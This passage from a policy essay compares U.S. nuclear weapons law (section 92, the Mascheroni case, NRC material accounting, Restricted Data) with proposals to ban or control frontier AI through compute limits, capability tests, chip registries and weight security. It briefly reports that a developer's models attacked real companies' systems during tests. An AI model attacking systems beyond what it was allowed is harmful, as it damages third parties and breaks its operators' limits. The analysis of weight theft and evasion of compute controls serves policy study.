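Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni is one of the few people who have been charged under section 92. He worked as a physicist from 1979 to 1988 at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory in New Mexico. He had long promoted his own design for producing nuclear fusion and attacked the official programme as a failure. His influential supporters included the former CIA director James Woolsey, who represented him for free in his disputes with security officials, according to FAS's *Former Los Alamos Physicist Charged with Selling Nuke Info*. According to the indictment, Mascheroni turned against the government after he failed in 2007 to get Congress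 to hold a hearing on its management of the weapons programme.

In March 2008 Mascheroni began talking to an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. The Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010) gives the prosecutors' account of what followed. He told the agent he could help Venezuela build a bomb within ten years. That November he left a disk containing a coded 132-page document, "A Deterrence Program for Venezuela", at a post office box. He wanted $793,000 for it. His wife Marjorie, who had also worked at Los Alamos, edited the document. The following June the agent left him $20,000 in cash and more questions, and he replied with another 39 pages. Venezuela had no part in this, and prosecutors never accused it of wrongdoing.

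The September 2010 indictment had 22 counts, including charges that the couple had conspired and attempted to participate in the development of an atomic weapon. Congress had made such participation a crime only six years earlier. Without that provision, prosecutors would have had great difficulty applying section 92 to a man who had no uranium, no workshop and no real customer.

But the weapon charges, which carried a minimum sentence of 25 years, never reached a jury. Mascheroni pleaded guilty in June 2013 to passing on Restricted Data, keeping national defence information, taking government property and lying to the FBI. The plea agreement provided for a sentence of 24 to 66 months, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory Plead Guilty*. In January 2015 a judge sentenced him to 60 months (the Department of Justice's *Former Los Alamos National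 Laboratory Scientist Sentenced to Prison* (2015)). His wife received a year and a day.

No court therefore decided whether writing a plan for a nonexistent customer counts as participating in the development of a weapon. The government could settle the case because it had other crimes to charge, above all the disclosure of secret nuclear data. Prosecutors enforcing an AI ban would mostly lack that alternative unless Congress also made AI research secret.

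### Section 92 applied to a frontier model

Suppose Congress simply added AI to section 92, and a company then sold a frontier model that can write software and also find a weakness in a network and break in. The example is realistic, since Anthropic has disclosed that its models attacked real companies' systems during tests.

The company would first argue that a model is not a "device". Its weights are a file, and the Atomic Energy Act treats devices and information separately. Plans, drawings and specifications count as a "design", which the Act controls through secrecy. Weights do not fit well in either category. Someone with the plans for a bomb still has to get the material and build it, but someone with the weights only has to load them onto suitable computers. Prosecutors could argue that a computer loaded with the weights is the device, but then deleting the file would stop the computer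 from being a weapon, and a copy on a portable drive would be legal.

Congress could solve this by naming model weights in the statute, but the list of forbidden acts would then have strange results. A warhead is in one place and has one holder, while a developer keeps backups of a model, and thousands of strangers may have copies if it has published the weights. Each of those strangers would face at least 25 years in prison. Customers who reach the model over the internet would be using it without possessing it. Congress would have to decide which AI users it wanted to punish, a choice it never had to make for atomic weapons because a member of the public cannot use one by accident.

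"Principal purpose" is much harder to repair. The company would use its sales figures to prove in court that customers mostly use the model to write software. If a criminal took a copy, trained it a little further on break-ins and sold it as a hacking tool, his version would meet the definition, even though its weights would be almost identical and it might well be weaker than the original. Purpose is a good guide to danger for bombs, because a warhead has no other use, but a bad one for general-purpose software.

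A broader phrase would create the opposite problem. The international protocol on blinding lasers bans weapons designed to blind people permanently as their only combat function or "as one of their combat functions". If Congress banned every model that has breaking into networks as one of its functions, the ban would cover the software-writing model and the products of security firms, which find holes in their customers' networks by attacking them. If Congress then added the peaceful-purpose exception from the biological weapons statute, every AI company would qualify for it, and the ban would reach only people who hold a model in order to attack someone. Existing laws against computer crime already cover much of what those people do.

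The word "knowingly" would also be a problem in an AI ban. Bomb-makers know what they are making, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only when they test it after training. Under a statute like section 92, a developer would become guilty of possession only when it read test results showing a banned capability, which would give it a strong reason not to test. A workable ban would have to protect developers who test a model, report what they find and secure or delete the weights.

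### A limit on training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity, has drafted a treaty that avoids the question of purpose altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China that would limit how much compute anyone may use in training:

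- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. This applies to every model made before the treaty.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP needs approval first. They must disclose the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
- Anyone may train with less than 10²² FLOP without asking.

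These limits are low enough that the 100-billion-weight model described earlier would need six times the maximum to train. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly four and five times the maximum. People could still run both, because Scher and colleagues want to stop further advances while preserving access to existing AI. The draft treaty therefore forbids only the making of new systems above the limit, whereas Section 92 forbids possession and use as well as manufacture.

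A numerical threshold suits criminal law because developers can calculate the compute in advance and know whether they would be committing a crime, and a court can check the figure afterwards. The proposed treaty would bind governments, each of which would have to write its own offences. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They are right, but kilotons measure the explosion itself, whereas FLOP measure an input to a model, and the same amount can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

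A compute limit would therefore forbid some large models that pose no threat, such as systems for driving cars or reading medical scans. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects. The ban would then depend partly on officials' judgment of what is safe, which a numerical limit was meant to avoid.

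It would also miss dangerous systems. The software-writing model that can break into networks would stay legal if its developer had trained it before the treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. Writing in 2025, they wanted to stop development before anyone reached that point.

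The treaty's total includes all computation that changes a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another gap is that it leaves out the compute a model uses to answer a question, although developers can get better answers from the same weights by letting the model work for longer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers disagree about whether thresholds should include this compute.

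The limits on further training look weak for a more practical reason. The treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues say an illegally large training run on that hardware would be infeasibly slow. At the chips' combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which supports their claim for new models. But reaching 10²³ FLOP, the threshold for further training, would take only about ten weeks. Real training runs at perhaps less than half the rated speed, so a determined group might need six months to give an existing model more training than the treaty allows.

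Scher and colleagues also expect any fixed limit to become less effective, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. They would therefore restrict AI research and allow only approved techniques in the larger training runs. They would also let the head of the technical body lower the limits immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to the change. Congress did something similar when it let the Commission define reactors by rule. Changing the limits this way is harder when breaking them carries a 25-year prison sentence, since a training run that was lawful when it began could become a serious crime within days. The law would need to protect runs already under way, or at least give developers time to stop.

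Others have proposed enforcing a limit through hardware rather than mainly through punishment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on who can obtain large clusters of chips and how they configure them.

### A limit on dangerous capabilities

Scher and colleagues would prefer to restrict training according to what the finished system can do. They chose to restrict it by compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A ban based on capability could forbid people to release, possess or use a model that fails a test, but a developer could not know beforehand whether a training run would end in a crime.

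Defining banned models by what they can do has the great advantage of targeting the danger itself. The ban would cover a model that can break into networks, whatever the company sold it for and however little compute it took, but not a huge model that can only forecast the weather. The smallpox law takes this approach when it bans any virus that can cause smallpox in humans.

Testing an AI model is less repeatable than sequencing a virus, where two laboratories will get the same answer. The result depends on how testers prompt the model, which tools they provide, how many attempts they allow and which version they test. A company may sell a model that refuses to attack networks but would readily attack them without its safeguards. If the law judged the product as sold, a thief could steal the weights of a model that had passed the test, remove the safeguards and have a weapon. Judging the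 weights without safeguards would forbid many products that are safe in customers' hands.

Even careful testers may fail to find the instructions that bring out a dangerous ability, and someone may add one later with a little more training. A pass therefore means only that these testers did not get dangerous behaviour from this version. That is useful evidence for a regulator deciding whether to allow a release, but in a criminal trial it would encourage each side to bring its own experts and test.

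Supporters of capability limits can answer that the law need not rely on tests alone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* calls compute thresholds an "initial filter" for finding models that may pose a high risk. A combined system would use compute to decide which models must be tested, and the test results to decide what developers may do with them. Amodei's proposal for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block releases is close to this. Such a system would be a sensible way to regulate, but it resembles reactor licensing much more than section 92. The crime would be to train or release a large model without the required tests, which a court could establish without deciding whether the model was a weapon.

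A criminal ban on AI capabilities would work best for those that are narrow, could cause a catastrophe and are of little use to ordinary customers. Detailed help with making a biological weapon is a better candidate than skill at finding software flaws, because programmers need that skill to fix them. But medical researchers would want some of the same knowledge that goes into a biological weapon, and Congress would have to decide who could authorise their work, as it did for smallpox.

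### A ban on superintelligence

Tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025. Scher and colleagues report that it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligence generally means AI that far outperforms people at practically all intellectual tasks. The Statement defines what it opposes by what developers are trying to build, and does not specify the details of a law.

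Such a ban is appealing because it would target a project that several companies openly pursue and leave alone the chatbots, coding tools and medical systems that people already use. Many AI companies have said they want to build systems better than humans at every cognitive task, so at present prosecutors could use the companies' own announcements as evidence.

They would not have that evidence for long, because a company could remove the word "superintelligence" from its website and continue the same research, describing it as work on better coding assistants. A small start-up that promised superintelligence to attract investors would be guilty even if it had no chance of building it. Anyone who created a superintelligence by accident would not be guilty, although it would be just as dangerous as one built on purpose.

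Mascheroni was nowhere near building a bomb, but prosecutors could recognise a plan for one when they read it because physicists know the steps involved. Nobody knows which steps lead to superintelligence. An improvement in training might be an important advance towards it, or might only make a model better at routine work such as spreadsheets.

A statute could define superintelligence by its abilities instead of its makers' aims, as Scher and colleagues do in their draft treaty. They describe it as any AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No safe test could confirm that a system meets this definition, and conclusive evidence would come too late for a court to act on it. For this reason, they also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and refer to the rest of the treaty for what those activities are.

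The treaty then closes the gap by requiring governments to presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and exceeds the training limits is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, a ban defined by aim becomes a ban on using too much compute, with the strengths and weaknesses of that definition. Scher and colleagues have a reasonable defence. They think the danger is extinction and that nobody knows how much training would cause it, so they would rather stop many harmless projects than miss the fatal one. Readers who put the risk much lower, or who doubt that compute is a good guide to it, will think the ban stops too many harmless projects.

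The presumption might work between governments, but it would fail in an American criminal court. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a judge may not instruct jurors to assume what the defendant intended. Congress would therefore have to make exceeding the compute limit itself a crime. It could then cite superintelligence in the statute's preamble as the reason for the limit, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone was trying to build it.

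## Tracking uranium and plutonium, and the difference with chips and model weights

Prosecutors have rarely used section 92, probably because other rules stop people long before they have a weapon. Section 57 of the Atomic Energy Act makes it illegal to own, possess, receive or transfer special nuclear material without a licence. Every nuclear bomb needs this material, so the government can enforce the ban on weapons by tracking the material, whatever its holders intend.

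An AI ban would need something officials could track as reliably as uranium and plutonium. The main candidates are the chips developers use for training and the model weights that training produces.

### Licences, categories and guards

A company needs a licence even to receive reactor fuel. Radiant, a private firm developing a one-megawatt reactor, wants to receive fuel at a site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The NRC accepted its application for review on 1 May 2026. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that on 23 November the NRC published a finding that the project would have no significant environmental impact, but had not yet granted the licence. The licence would let Radiant receive and store fresh fuel and prepare it for use. The company would need separate approval for later stages, such as fuelling and testing the reactors.

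How strictly a licensee must guard its material depends on what it has and how much. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* for the security rules convert different materials into a common unit:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Each gram of plutonium counts as 2.5 grams towards the total, and uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. A total of 5,000 grams or more is a "formula quantity", also called Category I, and triggers the strictest rules. For example, a laboratory with 2,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,300 grams of plutonium has a total of 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,300 = 5,250 grams, so it is in Category I. Either material alone would put it in Category II. The laboratory can't avoid Category I by moving the plutonium next door, because the NRC may count neighbouring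 sites together.

Enrichment matters as much as quantity. A large power reactor contains tonnes of uranium-235, but its fresh fuel is in Category III, the lowest, if it is enriched to less than 10 percent. A thief would need an enrichment plant to make the fuel usable in a weapon. For highly enriched uranium or plutonium, Category III starts just above 15 grams.

The definitions describe the physical defences in detail. A vault has no windows, and its walls, floor, roof and doors must delay a break-in. A fence counts as a barrier only if it is at least eight feet high, including the barbed wire on top. A guard must wear a uniform and carry a gun.

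In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with objectives that licensees could meet in different ways. The Commission estimates that the package, which also relaxes drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The same month, it proposed looser licensing rules for nuclear materials and called them "deregulatory", according to Power Magazine. The licensing proposal does not list Part 74, which contains the accounting rules, among the regulations it would amend.

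### Accounting for the material

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985) requires a licensee that ships a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 to report the transfer by the end of the next working day. The recipient has ten days to file its own report. A licensee that discovers a theft, a loss or an attempted theft must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

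Paperwork can't prove that the material is still in the building, so licensees also have to measure what they have. They then calculate the inventory difference:

ID = BI + A − R − EI

BI is the inventory at the start of the period, A is what the plant added, R is what it removed, and EI is what staff measured at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 35 should have 105. If staff measure 104.6, the inventory difference is 0.4 kilograms.

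Those 400 grams may be stuck in the pipes, mixed with waste, or stolen. They may also never have existed, since every measurement has some error. The regulations limit this error according to how dangerous the material is. A plant that works with low-enriched uranium must keep twice the standard error of its inventory difference below 9 kilograms of uranium-235 or 0.25 percent of its active inventory, whichever is larger. The standard error is the typical size of a difference that comes from measurement alone, and the active inventory is roughly everything the plant measured in that period. At a plant with an active inventory of 10 tonnes, the limit is 25 kilograms.

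Licensees therefore have to report every gram, even though they can't measure precisely enough to confirm the total. The error is tolerable for low-enriched uranium because nobody can make a weapon from it without enriching it further. Licensees with formula quantities follow tighter rules. They report their balances twice a year and test individual production steps by comparing actual output with expected output. A gap above a preset threshold sets off an alarm, as does any sign that material is flowing where none should be.

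Enrichment plants have equipment that could produce material more dangerous than their licence allows. They must therefore also run a detection programme, independent of the production staff, to catch anyone enriching uranium to 20 percent or more.

Inventory accounting works because matter doesn't vanish. Some of the material decays or splits in a reactor, but physicists can calculate how much. If someone takes a kilogram out of a plant, a good enough measurement will show that it's missing.

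### The uranium missing from NUMEC

Measurements were not good enough at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which processed highly enriched uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the AEC found that the company could not account for roughly 90 kilograms of it, more than fifteen times today's formula quantity. Some officials came to suspect that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme. The company's founder, Zalman Shapiro, denied it, and prosecutors never charged anyone. The plant also lost uranium in its waste and equipment, and several federal investigations failed to establish how much of the shortfall these losses explained.

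The government still owned the uranium, and NUMEC had to pay for what was missing. The AEC had assumed that companies would take good care of such an expensive material if they had to pay for losses. But charging for losses doesn't deter a thief who values the uranium more than its price, and it doesn't help investigators find out where the uranium went.

NUMEC's losses had built up over several years before inspectors added them up, so nobody could say when any particular kilogram had disappeared. Today's tests of individual production steps are a response to that kind of problem, since they can show a loss soon after it happens and narrow down where.

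Even so, the failed accounting put a rough upper limit on the possible damage. Anyone who had the missing uranium would have had about 90 kilograms and could not have made more from it.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares training a frontier model with enriching uranium. Training requires advanced chips and enrichment requires uranium, inputs that are hard to produce and that governments could regulate. Both also need large sites that are difficult to hide.

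Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that chips may be even easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each of the sensitive goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or friendly countries. The most advanced AI chips also make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a law could require them to be tracked without covering phones, cars or ordinary computers.

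He proposes giving each of these chips an identity number and recording every transfer in a registry, from the factory to the data centre to the chip's destruction. The registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The last registered holder would be responsible for a missing chip, and auditors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were there.

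*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a similar proposal, mainly to keep AI away from terrorists and hostile small states. Dan Hendrycks runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need an export licence naming the chips and the recipient. Officials would inspect data centres, and sealed cameras would show that the chips were still in place. Officials would verify the disposal of old chips so that nobody could declare them broken and then resell them.

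The inventory equation works very well for chips. A data centre that starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and scraps 5,000 should have 115,000. Auditors can count them exactly, without the kind of estimate needed for uranium or plutonium stuck in a plant's pipes.

Unlike uranium, chips can also help to enforce the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a chip could estimate its position by timing signals from several known landmarks, and shut down if it had left the permitted country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a fresh authorisation code. The position would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which would reveal a chip smuggled abroad but not one moved across town, so inspectors would still have to visit.

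A second kind of check would look at what the chips are doing. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends random chips a mathematical puzzle. A chip that is slow to solve it may be busy with a training run that its owner has not declared. The auditor learns only that the chip is occupied, so the check would not expose the owner's trade secrets. This is much like the duty of enrichment plants to detect unauthorised enrichment, and it would matter for the same reason: a company can use permitted equipment for a forbidden purpose.

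Losing a few hundred chips would also be much less dangerous than losing a few kilograms of uranium. Five kilograms of uranium metal would fit inside a drinks can, so a single theft can be a disaster. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days, assuming they achieve 40 percent of their rated speed. At 2025 prices those chips cost about $900 million. A smuggler who got away with a few hundred would have far too few for a frontier training programme. Belfield therefore thinks random audits would be enough to find diversion on a scale that matters.

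### The reply that AI has no equivalent of plutonium

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison. Its central argument is about excludability, or how far anyone can keep others from getting a resource. Suppliers of plutonium and enriched uranium can decide who gets a nuclear weapon. The article accepts that chips are the closest equivalent in AI and that very few companies make the best ones, but gives several reasons why controlling them would not have the same effect.

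Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments had found only a small amount of chip diversion. Later reports describe large quantities of advanced Nvidia chips being smuggled into China despite export controls. These reports weaken his claim, but they are poor evidence about whether a chip registry would work, because the smugglers were evading export rules that did not require anyone to track each chip after its sale. Uranium also went missing from NUMEC under loose rules, which the government then tightened.

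AI Frontiers also predicts that the present suppliers will lose their dominance of the market, since export controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. Belfield thought that would take years, if not decades. If he is right, chip controls can work for a considerable time, but a permanent ban on some kind of AI could not rely on them alone.

The article's strongest point is that a developer with a better training algorithm needs fewer chips for the same result, whereas a bomb-maker needs fissile material no matter how good the engineering is. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly, if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if adding compute stopped improving models.

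Hendrycks and colleagues answer that compute is the dominant influence on what AI can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. The correlation shows that larger training runs tend to produce better models, but not that reaching a given score will take as much compute next year as it does now. A ban on a dangerous capability depends on that compute requirement not falling.

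Neither side stresses another difference enough. A bomb contains its fissile material, so controlling the material means controlling every bomb made from it, but a trained model doesn't contain the chips that produced it. After training, the developer can put the weights on other machines in another country, and even a perfect record of the original chips won't help anyone find them. Tracking chips is therefore a good way to regulate the training of new models but a much weaker way to control existing ones.

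### How a compute threshold loses its force

The formula quantity can stay at 5,000 grams for decades because uranium-235 doesn't change. Enrichment has become cheaper. Modern centrifuges use a small fraction of the electricity that older plants needed and are easier to hide, but a thief or smuggler still has to obtain enriched uranium in amounts that a scale can measure.

A limit on training compute has no such fixed basis. If developers need *r* times less compute each year to reach the same level of ability, then the time it takes for the requirement to fall by a factor of 100 is

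years = ln(100) / ln(*r*)

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, and a law requires approval for any training run of that size. The table shows how much compute developers would need for the same capability later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
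| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |

In every row, the compute needed for the capability falls below the legal threshold within a year. By the time 10²⁴ FLOP is enough, training for 100 days would take about 290 H100 chips instead of 29,000. A group could fit these into an ordinary server room, and a smuggler could plausibly supply them. The operators of a chip registry could safely ignore a few hundred missing chips at the start, but by this point they would have to find them.

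Nobody knows the rate of improvement precisely. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, assume a gain of about 3 times a year. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of about 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A gain of 6 times a year is slightly above that range. A hundredfold fall in the compute needed would take nearly eight years at the slow end of the range and less than three at the fast end.

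Even that range may be too narrow for a legislator's purposes. The Epoch researchers measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, not how well they could attack a network or design a virus. Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones, so a small group might gain less than the average. But developers now add a lot of ability to a model after its main training, and an estimate based on predicting text misses most of this.

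A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold every year, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Belfield, who describes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard in 2024 (the EU's AI law uses 10²⁵), says the threshold should instead rise over time so that it applies only to a few of the largest models. Raising it would keep the regulator's attention on the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet. If the threshold fell, the rules would continue to cover a known danger as it got cheaper to produce, and would apply to more and more companies, then universities, and eventually hobbyists.

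A law could set both a high compute threshold for testing new models and a separate one that falls over time for capabilities that tests have already shown to be dangerous. But the falling threshold would work only until the training run needed to produce those capabilities became too small to detect, whereas controls on uranium have no comparable time limit.

### Copying and stealing model weights

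Nuclear accounting does not work for model weights. Suppose a developer has one copy of a model on its server. During the accounting period, the developer adds and removes no copies, but a thief downloads the file. The developer still has one copy at the end of the period, so the inventory difference is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, and the accounts don't show the theft.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights) takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transmit the whole model in about 13 minutes.

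NRC licensees must report a theft within an hour of discovering it, partly to help investigators recover the material. An hour would be long enough to copy stolen model weights several times. Police could seize the thief's computer, but they could not be sure that no other copies existed. The thief could also sell the model to a hundred buyers and still keep it, while someone with stolen uranium has to choose between using it and selling it.

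Developers cannot detect stolen weights by checking for missing material, but they can make theft harder by monitoring the data that leaves their computers, like the nuclear plants whose alarms detect material flowing where it should not. They can also cap that data, because a model's answers are short pieces of text and its weights are enormous. If the computers that hold the weights could send out only one gigabyte a day, a thief would need about 1,000 days to extract a terabyte. A popular service sends out much more than a gigabyte of text a day, so the developer would have to divide its system into sections, each with its own cap. It would also need a separate, closely guarded route for moving the weights to new data centres.

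Another defence is encryption. Belfield suggests requiring advanced chips to have secure enclaves, protected areas where a chip can decrypt data and work on it without exposing it to the rest of the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 already has features of this kind. A thief who copied encrypted model weights could not use them without the key. A key is much easier to guard than a file that engineers use every day, though it can also be copied.

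None of these measures is reliable against the best-equipped attackers. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The top two levels are for attacks by states. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but better software can only partly protect against employees with legitimate access. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some employees might leak a model out of conviction, and that strict security slows down everyone else's work.

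Some people copy a model without obtaining its weights. In a method called distillation, they buy access to the model, collect many of its answers and train a second model on them. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the security measures described above do nothing to prevent distillation.

All of this concerns developers that want to keep their weights private. A developer that has published its weights can delete the file from its website, and a court can order others to delete their copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded the file and 99.9 percent of them obey, ten copies remain, and any of their owners can publish it again. The government can revoke a uranium licence and collect the uranium, but it has no effective remedy once weights are published, so it would have to decide whether to allow publication beforehand.

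### What a thief needs to run a stolen model

A thief with the weights still needs hardware to run them. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 13 of them to hold a terabyte of weights. The thief would probably use two servers with eight chips each, which cost about $500,000 in total, because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Chips with 192 gigabytes each are now common in data centres, and six of those could hold the weights.

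He can reduce the requirement further by rounding the weights to half a byte each. This makes the model slightly less accurate, but it then fits on seven H100s. A model with a tenth as many weights, 100 billion, would take up about 50 gigabytes when rounded the same way and run slowly on a good desktop computer.

Someone who steals a model needs servers to run it, which is a real obstacle for a lone criminal but a trivial one for a government or a large gang. Thousands of ordinary businesses use the same servers, which he can buy or rent by the hour. Someone who steals uranium faces very different obstacles, because he still has to build a weapon, and that takes skills and equipment that few people have and that attract attention.

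Hardware limits the scale of what he can do much more than whether he can do it. With 16 chips, he can run one copy of the trillion-parameter model and share it among perhaps a few dozen tasks at once. A developer with 100,000 chips can run more than 6,000 copies. That difference matters a lot for crimes that depend on volume, such as attacking thousands of companies at once or running a huge fraud. It matters much less if the danger is that the model will explain to one person how to make a biological weapon, because that takes only one copy.

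Time sometimes helps defenders. AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of an AI system depends on how good it is, whereas even the oldest type of nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. A stolen model falls behind as developers release better ones, which defenders can use to find and fix the software flaws that the stolen model can exploit. But human biology can't be patched like software, so a model that can help make a dangerous virus this year may be nearly as dangerous in five years.

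Controls on chips could make a stolen model harder to run. Cloud companies could check who their customers are before renting out large amounts of computing power, and chips that need regular authorisation would eventually stop working for a thief. But to stop a thief from running a single copy, the government would have to control very small numbers of chips. Together, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a stolen model with a trillion parameters.

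## Secrecy by law: nuclear data and AI research

Chip controls cannot retrieve a model that someone has already copied, and they become less effective as developers find training methods that need fewer chips. Some writers on AI policy therefore want the government to be able to keep the methods secret. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent because it makes some nuclear facts secret even when a private citizen discovers them independently.

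### What counts as Restricted Data

Section 11(y) of the Act, in the text that the U.S. Congress compiled in 1998, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. It applies regardless of who produced the data.

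Government information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it under a presidential order. That order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it does not apply to a private physicist's notebook. But if the notebook contains a weapon design, the definition of Restricted Data covers the design as soon as it is written, which is why people call such data "born secret".

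The Department of Energy's rules are more cautious than the statute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), officials presume that new information within the definition is secret until the department's Director of Classification has examined it. But if someone in the United States produced the information without a government contract, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary must decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and cannot delegate the decision. An older rule, in the Code's *No comment policy* (2013), also required the department to publish a notice of each such decision, worded to protect national security and the private party.

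Read alone, the statute's definition makes the notebook secret as soon as the physicist writes in it, but under the rules it becomes secret only when the Secretary signs. Anyone copying the born-secret idea for AI would have to choose between these two versions. Automatic secrecy leaves researchers guessing whether their work is secret, while a signature requirement means an official has to find out about the work first.

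The U.S. Code lets officials release Restricted Data only if they find that publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security". They must keep the whole category under review. The energy and defence departments decide together whether to release data that mainly concern the military use of weapons, and the President settles any disagreement. They can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. Other government secrets can become public automatically on a set date, but the rules forbid this for Restricted Data, so a design from the 1950s stays secret until someone decides to release it.

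In the same part of the U.S. Code, Congress also called for sharing scientific information on atomic energy, because progress depends on a "free interchange of ideas and criticism". Secrecy is still the default, and publication requires a decision to release the information.

### Punishments, injunctions and patents

Under the U.S. Code, a person who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or to give an advantage to any foreign nation, friendly or hostile, can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years for someone who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" that the data will have either effect.

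A milder offence in the U.S. Code applies to current and former officials, members of the armed forces, contractors and licensees who knowingly give the data to an unauthorised person. Prosecutors need not show any harmful purpose, but the maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine.

An amateur who works out a weapon design from curiosity and locks it in a drawer holds Restricted Data but commits neither offence, because both involve passing the data to other people.

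Punishing a leaker cannot make a published fact secret again, so the Act also lets the government try to stop a leak before it happens. Under the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation.

Patents can also reveal secrets, because an inventor must disclose how an invention works to get one. The U.S. Code forbids patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. An invention with other uses can be patented, but its owner has no rights against anyone who uses it in a weapon. Inventors who discover something useful in producing or using special nuclear material must also report it or apply for a patent within 180 days. If they apply, the patent office gives the nuclear authorities access to the application. The duty to report may apply even to an amateur who keeps a weapon design to himself.

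Officials have applied the narrow-sounding phrase "useful solely" to research that looks civilian. According to *In re Brueckner* (1980), a decision of the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard patent appeals, the patent office's appeal board refused a patent on fuel for laser fusion. The examiner had shown that such fuel pellets served mainly to develop weapons, and the board relied on the Act's definition of an atomic weapon, which depends on a device's principal purpose.

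A similar bar on patents would cover few AI inventions, since almost every training method has civilian uses. AI companies also tend to protect their most valuable methods by keeping them secret, even from the patent office.

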